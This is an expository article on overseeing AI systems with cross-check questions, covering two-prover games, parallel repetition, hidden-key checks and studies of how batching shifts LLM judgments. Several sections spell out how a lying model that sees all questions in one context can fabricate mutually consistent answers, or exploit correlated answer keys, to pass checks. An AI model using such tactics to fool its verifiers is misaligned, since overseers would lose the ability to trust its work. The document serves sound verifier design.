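# Asking an AI system many cross-check questions at once: when batching adds confidence and when it allows correlated cheating

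## Cross-checks, contexts and two-prover games

Cross-checking is a way of overseeing an AI system whose work the overseer cannot verify directly. The overseer asks the system several related questions and checks whether the answers are consistent, as a tax inspector might compare a firm's invoices with its customers' receipts. A single prompt can hold dozens of such questions, so asking many of them takes little effort. But a system that reads all the questions before answering any can make its answers fit together, and twenty passed checks may then provide far less evidence than twenty independent ones would. The strength of the evidence depends on what the system could read while it wrote each answer and on how the overseer chose the questions.

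Cross-checks are needed when properly checking a piece of work would take nearly as much effort as doing it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and says, for each law, whether the company broke it. A human expert could read the same pages, but that is a lot of reading for one training label. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses the example of a long legal contract, where someone would have to judge every passage. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

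Both papers take their vocabulary from the theory of interactive proofs, a topic in cryptography and complexity theory. The verifier is the overseer (a person, a program or a weaker model) who asks the questions and accepts or rejects the answers. The prover is the AI system, or one isolated copy of it, whose answers the verifier is checking. In the company example, the verifier is the expert with too many pages to read, and the prover is the model with its list of broken laws. A prover may well be honest, but the mathematics assumes one that lies as skilfully as the test permits, because a test that stops that prover will also stop less skilful ones.

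### Checks with and without an answer key

The simplest way to test an untrusted prover is a hidden-key check, in which the verifier asks a question whose correct answer (the key) it already knows and keeps from the prover. For example, the overseer of the company review might mix in ten files in which an expert has already found the violation. Managers of human annotators call such items golden questions, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) is about using them to encourage careful work. The verifier can grade each answer on its own, regardless of what else the prover has written. However, somebody has to produce the keys, and there may be nobody who can do that for the hardest questions.

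A cross-check compares two or more answers with each other, so it needs no answer key. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds an evaluation method on this idea. One of its examples is the 2026 football World Cup, then three years away. To be consistent, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A verifier can check this without estimating Argentina's chances itself. In general, the verifier needs questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, and it looks for answers that violate that relation.

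Fluri and colleagues used chess to test a prover whose answers are beyond human judgement. In a position without pawns or castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who is winning. They generated 200,000 such positions, applied random symmetries, and measured how much the evaluation by Leela Chess Zero changed. This engine plays far above human level and scores positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Its evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. An amateur who could not evaluate the positions could still tell from such a change that the engine had got at least one evaluation wrong.

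A failed cross-check shows that at least one answer is false but not which one, so the amateur could not tell which of Leela's evaluations was wrong. A passed cross-check shows even less, because false answers can agree. Leela evaluates one board at a time, so it had no opportunity to make its numbers match, but a prover that saw both boards together could deliberately give them the same number to pass.

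The reliability of a cross-check, unlike that of a hidden-key check, depends on what the prover can see. The context of an answer is everything the model can read while writing it: the prompt, earlier turns, its own earlier answers, and any memory or files it can access. Two chat windows are separate contexts unless the model can open the same notes file from both. A batch is a set of questions that the verifier puts into one context for the model to answer together, such as twenty forecasting questions in one prompt.

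Some methods, such as peer prediction, get separate answers from separate participants. Peer prediction scores each participant's answer by comparing it with the others' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that such scores reward language models for honest and informative answers. A verifier with only one model has to create separate participants by opening more than one context.

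### Two suspects, two rooms

The theory of cross-checking is older than language models. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) sought cryptographic proofs that convince a verifier without revealing anything else. Earlier constructions relied on the unproven assumption that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Ben-Or and colleagues replaced this assumption with physical separation between two provers. The provers may talk for as long as they like beforehand and agree on a joint strategy. Once the questioning starts, they can neither exchange messages nor see what passes between the verifier and the other prover, so the verifier can check its two conversations "against each other".

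They compared the provers to two suspects who have worked long and hard on a joint alibi before the police question them in separate rooms. The interrogator's confidence depends on the suspects being unable either to communicate or to predict the questions. Two copies of one language model fit this comparison well. Their shared weights amount to a very thorough rehearsal, and any amount of rehearsal is allowed in the theory as long as the copies don't communicate afterwards.

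A two-prover game is the smallest version of such an interrogation. The verifier draws a pair of questions at random, by a procedure the provers know, sends one question to each prover, and accepts or rejects the pair of answers by a fixed rule. The value of the game is the highest probability of passing that any strategy can give the provers. For example, if an interrogator asks two suspects for the colour of the getaway car and accepts whenever they agree, the game has a value of 1, because the suspects can agree on a colour in advance. A useful game needs questions for which no set of answers prepared in advance passes on every pair.

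*Parallel Repetition* (Holenstein, 2006) gives a short argument that randomness does not help the provers. Suppose they share a list of coin flips and let their answers depend on it. Their chance of passing is the average over all possible lists, and at least one list gives them a chance no lower than that average. They can therefore fix that list in advance without lowering their chance, which turns each prover's strategy into a table with one answer for each question. The same holds for the random sampling a language model uses to pick its words, so an analysis of the best possible cheating can treat each prover as a fixed table.

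### A roster that cannot exist

One example will serve from here on. A hospital has 3,000 shifts to fill, and for each shift the roster records whether a senior nurse is on duty. The rules all have the form "exactly one of these three shifts has a senior nurse". A model claims to have a roster that obeys every rule. In truth the rules conflict, and every possible roster breaks at least 30% of them. (A program could read 3,000 entries in a moment. The roster stands in for work that is too long, or too dependent on human judgement, for the verifier to go through.)

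The verifier opens two contexts with a copy of the model in each. Call them the rule copy and the shift copy.

1. The verifier picks a rule at random, then picks one of that rule's three shifts at random.
2. It sends the rule to the rule copy, which reports the roster's entries for all three shifts.
3. It sends the single shift to the shift copy, which reports the entry for that shift. The shift copy does not learn which rule the verifier picked.
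4. The verifier accepts if the three entries obey the rule and the shift copy's entry matches the rule copy's entry for the same shift.

If the rule concerns shifts 14, 802 and 2,311, the rule copy might answer "yes, no, no", which obeys the rule. If the shift copy is asked about shift 802 and answers "yes", the verifier rejects.

*AM with Multiple Merlins* (Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz, 2014) describes this test for logical formulas, calling it the clause/variable game, and gives a short proof of how well a liar can do. The proof also applies to the roster because it uses only the fact that each rule involves three entries.

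The shift copy receives only a shift number, so its strategy is a table with one answer for each of the 3,000 shifts. This table is a complete roster. Every roster breaks at least 30% of the rules, so with probability at least 0.3 the verifier has picked a rule that the shift copy's roster breaks.

When the rule copy is asked about one of these broken rules, reporting the same three entries as the shift copy's roster violates the rule, and the verifier rejects. To obey the rule, it has to change at least one of the three entries. It has no information about which of the three shifts the verifier sent to the other context, and each is equally likely, so the shift copy is asked about a changed entry with probability at least 1/3. In that case the two answers disagree and the verifier rejects.

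The chance of rejection is therefore at least 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, so no strategy passes with probability above 0.9. If every roster breaks at least a fraction ε of the rules, the same steps show that the probability of passing is at most 1 − ε/3.

Lying copies can pass with probability 0.9 in some cases. Suppose the best roster breaks exactly 30% of the rules, and each broken rule has either no senior nurse or two. The shift copy answers from that roster, and the rule copy repairs each broken rule by changing one entry. The pair then fails only when the verifier asks about the changed entry, which happens one time in ten overall.

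The bound depends heavily on the 30%. If the best roster broke only one rule in 10,000, the bound would be about 0.99997, and a single test would hardly ever catch the lie. Aaronson and colleagues avoid this by first rewriting the formula using the PCP theorem, a result in complexity theory that turns any formula into one that is either fully satisfiable or far from it. Without that rewriting, a staffing problem as a hospital manager would write it may be neither.

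A test has completeness if an honest prover passes it. If the rules did not conflict and both copies answered from a roster that obeyed them all, they would pass every time. Soundness error is the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. Each game's value applies to one claim, so the soundness error is the highest value among the games for false claims. If every roster would break at least 30% of the rules whenever the claim is false, the roster test has a soundness error of at most 0.9. Ben-Or and colleagues required a verifier to accept true statements with probability above 2/3 and false ones with probability below 1/3, so a single roster test with a bound of 0.9 falls well short of the second requirement.

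### Twenty tests instead of one

Asking more questions can make a liar easier to catch. If a liar passes each check with probability v, and the checks are independent, the liar passes all n of them with probability v<sup>n</sup>. With v = 0.9, the liar has about a 12% chance of passing 20 checks and less than a 1% chance of passing 44.

Repetition also makes honest provers more likely to fail if they sometimes make mistakes. Honest provers that always pass a game will still always pass when it is repeated, as Braverman and Minzer (2026) point out in *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games*. But real models do make mistakes, and one that fails 1% of tests when answering honestly would pass all 44 of a set of independent tests only about 64% of the time.

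Whether a liar's chance of passing is v<sup>n</sup> depends on how the verifier arranges the questions. In parallel repetition, the provers play n independent copies of a game at once. Each prover receives all n of its questions together, and the provers must pass all n tests. In the roster example with n = 20, the rule copy gets twenty rules, the shift copy gets twenty single shifts, and the verifier rejects the claim if there is even one mismatch. According to Braverman and Minzer, parallel repetition is attractive because it widens the gap between true and false claims without adding provers or rounds.

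Lying provers can always treat the n tests separately and pass them all with probability v<sup>n</sup>, so their best chance is never lower than that. Researchers at first conjectured that it is never higher either. Holenstein recounts that Lance Fortnow then found a counterexample, a game in which two repetitions give the liars a better chance than v<sup>2</sup>.

A verifier with twenty roster tests to run has three layouts to choose from.

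| Layout | Contexts needed | What a copy can read as it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One shared context | 1 | all 20 rules and all 20 single shifts |
| Two batched contexts | 2 | the 20 rules, or the 20 single shifts |
| Fully separate contexts | 40 | one rule, or one shift |

Putting all the questions in one shared context is the easiest and most natural approach in a chat window. But this is not a two-prover game, because a single prover sees both questions in every test. The argument for 0.9 depends on each copy seeing only its own question, so it does not apply here.

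Giving two separate contexts a batch of questions each is parallel repetition of a two-prover game. The two copies still can't communicate, but each sees all its questions at once. The copy asked about shifts can let its answer about shift 802 depend on the other nineteen shifts on its list. Its answers therefore need not come from one roster fixed in advance, and multiplying 0.9 by itself doesn't give the chance that lying copies pass every check. Theorems on repeated games still bound that chance, but the bound shrinks more slowly than v<sup>n</sup>.

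Multiplying the pass probabilities is valid when the contexts are fully separate. Once the copies' shared strategy is fixed, including any shared coin flips, the result of each test depends only on its own pair of questions. The verifier drew the pairs independently, and lying copies pass each test with probability at most 0.9, so they pass all twenty with probability at most 0.9<sup>20</sup>. Averaging over the coin flips cannot raise this bound. The verifier can get the same isolation from a single machine by rewinding, which means restoring the model to a saved earlier state before each question. Both methods require forty separate answers. If the model must read the same fifty pages of background before each answer, it reads 2,000 pages in total, compared with fifty in one shared context.

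## Why one context that sees every question can pass a false batch

A shared context saves a lot of reading, but it makes the roster test useless. Suppose the verifier puts the rule question about shifts 14, 802 and 2,311 in the same context as the single question about shift 802. The model can answer "yes, no, no" to the first and "no" to the second. The three entries obey the rule and the two entries for shift 802 match, so the verifier accepts. For every rule, the model can make up three entries that obey it, copy the relevant one as its second answer, and pass with probability 1 without having a roster.

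The 0.9 bound no longer holds, because its proof assumes that the answers about single shifts come from one fixed roster. In a shared context, the system can answer "no" for shift 802 when the question appears with one rule and "yes" when it appears with another, so the verifier may never find a broken rule.

Asking the two questions in separate turns of the same conversation doesn't help. If the rule comes first, the model copies from its earlier answer. If shift 802 comes first, the model must choose an entry before it sees the rule, but it can make either choice fit. After a "yes" it can make the rule's other two entries "no", and after a "no" it can put the "yes" on one of the other two shifts. Guan and colleagues describe the same weakness in a more general setting, where a verifier asks a single prover for a few symbols of a long proof that the prover has never sent. The prover's answer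 to the second request can then depend on the first.

A prover that sees both questions of a two-prover game can pass whenever the questions have at least one acceptable pair of answers. In nearly any cross-check they always do, because a pair of questions with no acceptable answers would expose the false claim before the prover answered. A model that sees both World Cup questions can choose two probabilities that fit together. A careless model may still contradict itself, and researchers have to measure how much a real model's answers depend on the rest of its prompt. But a check that only careless provers fail gives no bound on what a skilful liar can do.

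### How much a random batch constrains a liar

If twenty roster tests share one context and the verifier judges each test separately, the liar passes all twenty with probability 1. The verifier can also reject any batch that contains two different entries for the same shift, but this only matters when two of the rules share a shift, which is rare.

Suppose each rule involves three shifts drawn at random from the 3,000. Any two rules then give 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of shifts to compare, and each pair matches with probability 1/3,000. Twenty rules form 190 pairs of rules, so we expect about 190 × 9/3,000 = 0.57 of them to share a shift. In about 56% of batches, no two rules share a shift, so there is nothing for the added condition to check.

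Even when rules overlap, the liar can usually satisfy all of them by working down the list. If a new rule contains one shift that already has an entry, the liar keeps that entry and can always fill in the other two to satisfy the rule. The liar can get stuck only when a rule contains two or more shifts that already have entries. For example, if two are already "yes", the rule is broken whatever the third entry is. About 0.7% of random batches of twenty contain such a rule. The liar can therefore pass more than 99% of batches this way, while twenty independent tests would let a liar through at most 12% of the time.

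The remaining 0.7% rarely expose a liar either, because a liar who reads the whole list first can plan ahead. Any two rules that share a shift can both hold if that shift is "yes" and all the others are "no". Checking the possible overlaps shows that any three rules can also hold together. The smallest set that cannot has four rules, such as the four made by leaving out each of shifts 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. If only one of those shifts has a senior nurse, the rule that omits it has none, and if two or more do, at least one rule has more than one. Twenty rules picked at random from 3,000 shifts will almost never contain such a set, though a verifier could choose overlapping rules on purpose.

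A large enough random batch does catch the liar. There are 2<sup>3000</sup> possible rosters, and each satisfies all n randomly chosen rules with probability at most 0.7<sup>n</sup>. The chance that any roster satisfies the whole batch is at most 2<sup>3000</sup> × 0.7<sup>n</sup>, which drops below one in a thousand at n = 5,850. This estimate is cautious, so a smaller batch may be enough. But 5,850 rules contain 17,550 entries, nearly six times as many as the roster, so a verifier with time to check them would also have time to read the whole roster.

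### Why secret keys survive a shared context

Hidden-key checks are different because seeing all the questions together doesn't help a model that can only guess. Suppose a model claims it can tell from a shift's written report whether a senior nurse was on duty. The payroll office knows the answer for past shifts. For each question, the verifier flips a coin, picks a past shift with a senior nurse if it lands heads and one without if it lands tails, and shows the model the report. If the reports contain no clue, the claim is false and the model can only guess, so it passes one check with probability 1/2. It passes twenty with probability 1/2<sup>20</sup>, about one in a million, even if it reads all twenty reports in one context before answering any.

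In general, suppose the verifier draws each question and its key independently of the others, and the best strategy passes a single check with probability v. Then the best strategy for n checks in one context passes them all with probability exactly v<sup>n</sup>. The proof takes three steps.

1. Fix the n questions that the prover sees. Each key depends only on its own question and on the verifier's private coin flips for that question. Knowing all the questions therefore leaves the keys independent of each other.
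2. For any list of answers, the probability that all of them match their keys is the product of the separate probabilities. Changing one answer changes only one factor. The best list therefore consists of the best answer to each question taken alone, and reading the other questions gains the prover nothing.
3. Average over the questions. Since the verifier drew them independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Each average is v, which gives v<sup>n</sup>.

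The keys must be independent. Suppose a verifier picks exactly ten shifts with a senior nurse and ten without, and the model knows this. It can then answer "yes" to ten questions and "no" to the other ten. One of the 184,756 ways to do this is right, which makes the model's chance of passing more than five times as high as with coin flips. The problem is much worse if all twenty shifts come from a single week in which senior nurses were either always on duty or always absent. The keys are then all the same, and one guess passes the whole batch with probability 1/2. In both cases the model would still pass any single check with probability 1/2, so the verifier could not spot the problem by looking at the checks one at a time.

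The verifier must also be able to obtain enough keys. When a liar can only guess between two equally likely answers, seven keys reduce its chance of passing to below 1%. Those keys are easy to get from payroll records, but each key in the review of company records might require a full reading by an expert.

In a cross-check, one answer is used to check another, and in a shared context the prover writes both. The product rule still holds for the roster test, but v is now 1, so v<sup>20</sup> is also 1. *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia, 2021) gives the same bound for single-prover interactive proofs with several rounds, although the bound can fail for proofs that are sound only against computationally limited provers.

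### What a single prover can still prove

A verifier with one prover and no keys can still check answers by controlling when the prover learns each question. In an interactive proof, the prover must answer each random question before seeing the next, and its earlier answers restrict what it can say later. The 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single prover can use such exchanges to prove the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. Two separated provers can go further, to the class NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

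Guan and colleagues point out that neither theorem carries over to computations that consult an oracle, which is a source of answers that the verifier can question but cannot look inside, such as a human expert or the web. Most tasks that need oversight use one. Chen and colleagues designed single-prover proofs for these tasks, which assume that the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

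Suppose a contract review needs 10,000 human judgements, one per passage, and reports whether most passages favour the buyer. Suppose also that the verdict would stay the same even if 5% of the judgements were wrong. One of their protocols would then work as follows.

1. The prover carries out the whole review and records all 10,000 questions and answers. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of this list. The prover can later reveal single entries and show that they match the fingerprint, but it cannot alter them.
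2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed verdict.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, which is 40 here. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same 40 questions to a human expert and compares the answers.

If the verdict is false, robustness implies that more than 5% of the recorded answers are wrong. The chance that 40 random picks miss all of them is at most 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13%, and with 90 picks it falls below 1%. The formal theorem uses 2/ε picks, which is 40 when ε is 5%, and guarantees a soundness error of 1/2, a looser bound than 13%. The number of human judgements depends only on ε, so a contract with a million passages would also need 40.

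The fingerprint replaces the second room by forcing the liar to fix the entire list before it knows which entries the verifier will pick. In the shared context, the liar could choose its entries after reading the rules. The roster test can use the same order as the fingerprint. If the model writes out all 3,000 entries and the verifier stores them before choosing any rules, the answers do come from one roster. Each random rule then exposes the lie with probability at least 0.3, so twenty rules miss it with probability at most 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.08%, compared with 12% for fully separate contexts. However, the model must write out the whole roster.

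Chen and colleagues prove four such results. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the cost of reducing the soundness error further.

| Assumption | Provers it stops | Questions the verifier puts to the oracle | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust; no question depends on an earlier answer | all | 1/ε | grow with the depth of the computation |
| ε-robust; questions come in d levels, each depending on earlier ones | all | d/ε | grow with d times the depth |
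| ε-robust | computationally limited | 1/ε | a fixed number |
| the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | computationally limited | 1 | a logarithmic number |

The first two protocols use no cryptography, so the verifier needs more computing time. Its running time includes a term proportional to ε times the number of oracle questions times the depth (the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another), so it still grows with the size of the task. In the third protocol, the running time depends mainly on 1/ε and the length of the input. To bring the soundness error of the first two down to 2<sup>−σ</sup>, Chen and colleagues run about σ copies of their building blocks in parallel with the same prover, which is safe because of the product rule. The fourth protocol drops robustness and compares two low-degree polynomials at one random point, which is enough because different low-degree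 polynomials agree at very few points. A database can be encoded as such a polynomial, but there is little reason to expect human judgement to take that form.

Robustness is a demanding assumption. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient protocol of this kind exists for all oracle computations. If the output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues argue that human judgement is error-prone anyway, so an output that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much. They also suggest adding redundancy, such as by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

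Asking five people about each passage works better for a verdict about most passages than for one about all of them. If the question is whether every passage of the contract is correct, one bad passage among 10,000 changes the answer. Five judgements per passage don't make that verdict robust, because a liar can hide the bad passage by falsifying three of them. Those three are among 50,000 judgements, an even smaller share than one in 10,000, so random checks will almost certainly miss them. Chen and colleagues list as open questions how far redundancy can make tasks robust and which realistic oversight tasks already are. Their protocols also require the verifier to have a full description of the computation, so they don't cover tasks that nobody knows how to break down into steps.

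## How language models' answers depend on the other questions in a prompt

Even an honest model may answer a question differently when other questions share its prompt. Most researchers who have studied batching wanted to save money, since a batch needs only one copy of the instructions.

Answers in a batch can affect one another because nearly all of today's chat models are decoder-only, meaning they generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute each token from all the text before it. Suppose a prompt lists 25 comments and asks for a harm rating of each. When the model generates the twelfth rating, its input includes the other 24 comments and its own first eleven ratings. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, call the influence of the other comments the text channel and the influence of the earlier ratings the verdict channel. In symbols, the model computes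 the probability p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>), where x is the list of comments and y<sub>t</sub> is the rating in position t.

A model is separable if neither channel nor an item's position affects its answers. Formally, let an arrangement c consist of an item's slot in the prompt, the set of other items in the batch, and the order of those other items. Let Y<sub>i</sub>(c) be the model's answer to item i in arrangement c. The model is separable if Y<sub>i</sub>(c) = Y<sub>i</sub>(c′) for every item i and any two arrangements c and c′.

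Separability would make the roster test work even in a shared context, because the model's answers about single shifts would again form one fixed roster. But a lying prover has no reason to answer this way, and Xie and Alanwar's measurements show that models don't answer this way even when they have no incentive to lie.

### The same items in new batches

Xie and Alanwar used three tasks with 2,000 items each. In the harm task, a model rated social-media comments on a five-level scale, and the top three levels counted as harmful. In the grading task, it compared students' short science answers with a reference answer and marked them incorrect, partly correct or correct. In the star task, it predicted customers' star ratings from their reviews of local businesses, and four or five stars counted as positive.

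Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) judged every item both alone and in batches of 25, using three independent random divisions of the items into batches. The models always picked the most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause differences. A decision flips if a model judges an item harmful, correct or positive in one batch but not in another. If an item gets a "yes" in a fraction p of all possible arrangements, two random batches disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). An item with p = 0.9 therefore flips 18% of the time.

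Trivial changes to a prompt can also affect a model's answers, so Xie and Alanwar measured the effects of three such changes as baselines. They renamed the item labels, reworded the instruction, and reran the same prompts one at a time to see how much rounding differences on the graphics card mattered. They later repeated the harm and grading tasks with four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters.

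| Decisions that flipped | Harm | Grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random batch, 4–9 billion parameters | 13.0–16.2% | 10.7–21.7% | 2.9–3.9% |
| Largest baseline, 4–9 billion parameters | 4.4–6.5% | 4.2–8.4% | 1.3–2.2% |
| New random batch, 14–32 billion parameters | 8.4–14.6% | 5.9–10.6% | not tested |
| Largest baseline, 14–32 billion parameters | 2.6–5.5% | 1.8–4.7% | not tested |

On the harm and grading tasks, moving a question to a new batch changed about one decision in seven for the smaller models and one in ten for the larger ones. For example, one student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which matches the reference answer. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 marked this correct with 97% confidence when it graded the answer on its own. In one random batch, it marked the same answer partly correct with a confidence that rounds to 100%, and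 it did so even with new labels or a reworded instruction. In another batch, it marked the answer correct again.

Models changed their decisions less often when they were confident, but they still changed some. When a model was unsure about an item when judging it alone, its decision flipped between batches 14–38% of the time, compared with 6–21% when it was sure. The star task has few ambiguous reviews, which helps explain its low flip rate. Smaller batches help only somewhat. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of harm and grading decisions differed from the single-item decisions, compared with 12–23% for batches of fifty.

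It is unclear whether batching still changes decisions in the strongest current models, which are much larger than any of these. In the Qwen3 family, batching flipped 24.0% of harm decisions at 1.7 billion parameters and 12.8% at 8 billion. Renaming the labels flipped 24.2% and 1.1%, so sensitivity to labels fell much faster than sensitivity to other items. On a different sample of comments, batching changed 17.0% of the 32-billion-parameter model's decisions. Xie and Alanwar report an earlier test of a closed model that moderates Chinese comments. Batches of 16 changed 9.2% of its decisions on one test set and 10.7% on another, while repeating the same batches changed less than 2%.

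### Why accuracy scores miss the flips

Other researchers have concluded that batching is safe. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets about content moderation in batches of 1 to 1,000. For six of the eight, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within two percentage points of accuracy with one, and token costs fell by more than 80%. The other two, both small OpenAI reasoning models, lost 27 to 36 points with batches of 250 or more. Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) proposed the technique in *Batch Prompting* and reported similar results for OpenAI's Codex model. On ten datasets, with the best batch size for each, batching changed accuracy by between −4.0 and +3.0 points.

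These results are compatible with high flip rates because accuracy depends only on how many answers are wrong, not on which ones. Suppose a model answers the same 100 yes-or-no questions in two different sets of batches and makes 20 mistakes each time. The number of flipped answers can range from 0, if the mistakes fall on the same questions, to 40, if they fall on entirely different ones. In general, if e<sub>A</sub> and e<sub>B</sub> are the two error rates and e<sub>AB</sub> is the share of questions answered wrong both times, the flip rate is e<sub>A</sub> + e<sub>B</sub> − 2e<sub>AB</sub>. When the two error rates are equal, the flip rate can therefore be anywhere from zero to twice the error rate.

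Pipal and colleagues shuffled their tweets once and kept that order throughout, so they never graded a tweet twice in different batches of the same size. Xie and Alanwar measured both AUROC and how often decisions flipped between batches, using the same items. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful comment gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. For the smaller models, batching changed AUROC on the harm and grading tasks by between −0.033 and +0.010, small enough to pass many validation checks, but 11–22% of decisions flipped between batches. On the harm task, the AUROC of Google's Gemma-4 rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835, although the model flagged 49% of the comments when it saw them alone and only 31% in batches.

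Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, found the same pattern when models decided which abstracts belong in a literature review. They gave two models 6,642 abstracts from five reviews, both one at a time and in batches of 20. Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

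In one of these reviews, batching raised Llama's F2 score for screening, which gives extra weight to finding the relevant studies, from 0.37 to 0.46. The score rose because the model found more relevant studies, but it also let in many irrelevant ones. Of the 114 decisions that changed, 29 became right and 85 became wrong.

The direction of Llama's changes suggests that it may partly judge abstracts relative to their batch. In the four reviews where fewer than 20% of the abstracts were relevant, batching made the model include more abstracts. In the one review where 53% were relevant, batching lowered the share it included by 25 percentage points. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may be moving towards including a middling share of each batch, but their design cannot confirm this and only one review was balanced. They also didn't repeat the single-item runs to measure how many decisions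 would have changed without batching. Random noise in Llama's batched answers was probably low, since adding a sentence about the expected share of relevant studies to the batched prompts changed none of its 6,642 decisions.

How much these flips matter depends on what the answers are for. A researcher who needs labels to be accurate on average may accept them if errors are no more frequent than before. But a verifier who compares two answers about the same item needs the answer to stay the same across batches. An honest model can fail this comparison because the item appeared in two different batches, and that possibility affects how many mismatches the verifier should tolerate.

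### Separating order, slot and neighbours

A new random batch changes an item's slot, which other items are in the batch with it, and the order of those other items. Xie and Alanwar separated these effects by varying some of the three factors and holding the others fixed. Their method relies on the fact that, for yes-or-no decisions, half the flip rate equals the part of the decision's variance that comes from whatever changed.

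For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the harm task, the calculation goes as follows.

1. A completely new batch flipped 14.9% of decisions. This covers all three effects.
2. Reordering the same 25 comments flipped 12.8%. This leaves out the separate effect of membership, which therefore accounts for 2.1 points, or about a seventh of the flips.
3. Keeping a comment in its slot and giving it 24 new neighbours flipped 13.0%. This leaves out the separate effect of the slot, which accounts for 1.9 points, or about an eighth.

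Most of the remaining flips come from the order of the neighbours, and a small part comes from slot and membership acting together. The neighbours' order was also the largest component for the other small models. Membership is harder to measure. Xie and Alanwar found that the measure they had chosen before the experiment gave too much weight to the first slot and exaggerated the role of membership. In a follow-up experiment, the models graded each batch in nine different orders. Membership accounted for 11–22% of the variation between batches, on the scale of the model's underlying scores, and the effect was statistically clear for all five models on both tasks.

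One proposed way to reduce flips is to grade the same batch in several orders and take the majority decision. This averages out the effects of order and position, but each item is still graded alongside the same other items. Even with nine orders, 52–60% of the flips between two different batches remained.

### Why small effects flip many decisions

Voting also reduces flips slowly, because the flip rate depends on the square root of the variance. Xie and Alanwar model each decision as a score that counts as "yes" above a fixed threshold. In their model, the rest of the batch shifts the score slightly up or down.

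A decision flips only if the threshold lies between the item's scores in the two batches. The typical distance between those scores is proportional to the standard deviation of the batch's effect. If the distance is small, the share of items close enough to the threshold to flip is proportional to that distance, so the flip rate is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

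Let D be the share of score variance that comes from the rest of the batch. If the scores are normally distributed and half of them lie above the threshold, the flip rate is arccos(1 − D)/π, which is close to √(2D)/π for small D. A batch effect that makes up 1% of the variance then flips 4.5% of decisions, and one that makes up 10% flips 14.4%. In the experiment, D was between 0.06 and 0.24 for harm and grading and below 0.01 for star ratings. AUROC falls in proportion to D, so a small batch effect can flip a noticeable share of decisions while barely changing AUROC.

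Halving the flips requires cutting the variance to a quarter, which means averaging the scores from four independent batches. A majority vote needs more than four batches because it ignores how far each score was from the threshold. Under the model, even if batch membership had no effect, a majority vote over nine question orders would still leave 42–45% of the flips.

Putting an item in many different batches also averages out the effect of which other items share its batch, but it doesn't recover the answer the model gives when given the item alone. Xie and Alanwar put every item in fifteen independent random batches. The majority decision still differed from the single-item decision for 8.4–17.8% of items, compared with 10.9–19.8% for a single batch. So batching also shifts some answers consistently in one direction.

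The single-item answer isn't necessarily better. When the two differed, the majority answer across fifteen batches matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten model-task combinations. Xie and Alanwar still recommend separate prompts for ambiguous items, since cached instructions or attention masks can limit the extra computation.

### Editing the text a model has read

To find out whether the effect comes from the model's earlier ratings or from the other items' texts, Xie and Alanwar edited the model's context partway through an answer. They placed 200 target items per task in the middle or last slot of a batch and let the model rate the items before the target. They then changed either those ratings or the other items' texts and checked which rating the model gave the target. When they changed nothing, the model repeated its original rating in 97.8–99.5% of the harm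 and grading cases.

| Edit | Target decisions changed, harm and grading |
|---|---|
| Earlier ratings taken from another batch, texts kept | 7–23% |
| Other items' texts taken from another batch, ratings kept | 9–26% |
| Both taken from another batch | 9–22% |
| The model's own earlier ratings shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier ratings lowered by one level where possible | 8–54% |
| Earlier ratings replaced by the model's single-item ratings | 2–12% |

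A model's answer to one item can depend on the text of the other items and on the answers it has already written. Changing both had less effect than the sum of the two separate changes for every model on both tasks, and often less than either change alone. Part of the reason may be that changing only one puts ratings from one batch next to texts from another, which they may not fit. This mismatch can itself affect the model's answers, so the separate figures may overstate how much the texts and the earlier answers each matter in a normal prompt.

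Comparing the first slot with later ones gives further evidence of the verdict channel without any edits. At the first slot, the model has read all 25 texts but hasn't written any ratings. Reordering most of the other items changed 4.0% of decisions there, compared with 9.9–11.8% in the four later slots that Xie and Alanwar examined.

### Related questions and earlier mistakes

In these experiments, the items in a batch were unrelated. Cross-checks use related questions, where an earlier answer can indicate what a later one should be. *SCBO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this deliberately to simulate survey respondents. The method groups questions on similar topics and puts the easier ones first, so that a correct early answer can help with harder ones. For example, how important religion is to someone may help predict that person's view of same-sex marriage. The paper reports that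 this usually makes predictions more accurate than asking each question separately and cuts token use by more than half. A verifier, however, wants answers that don't draw on one another.

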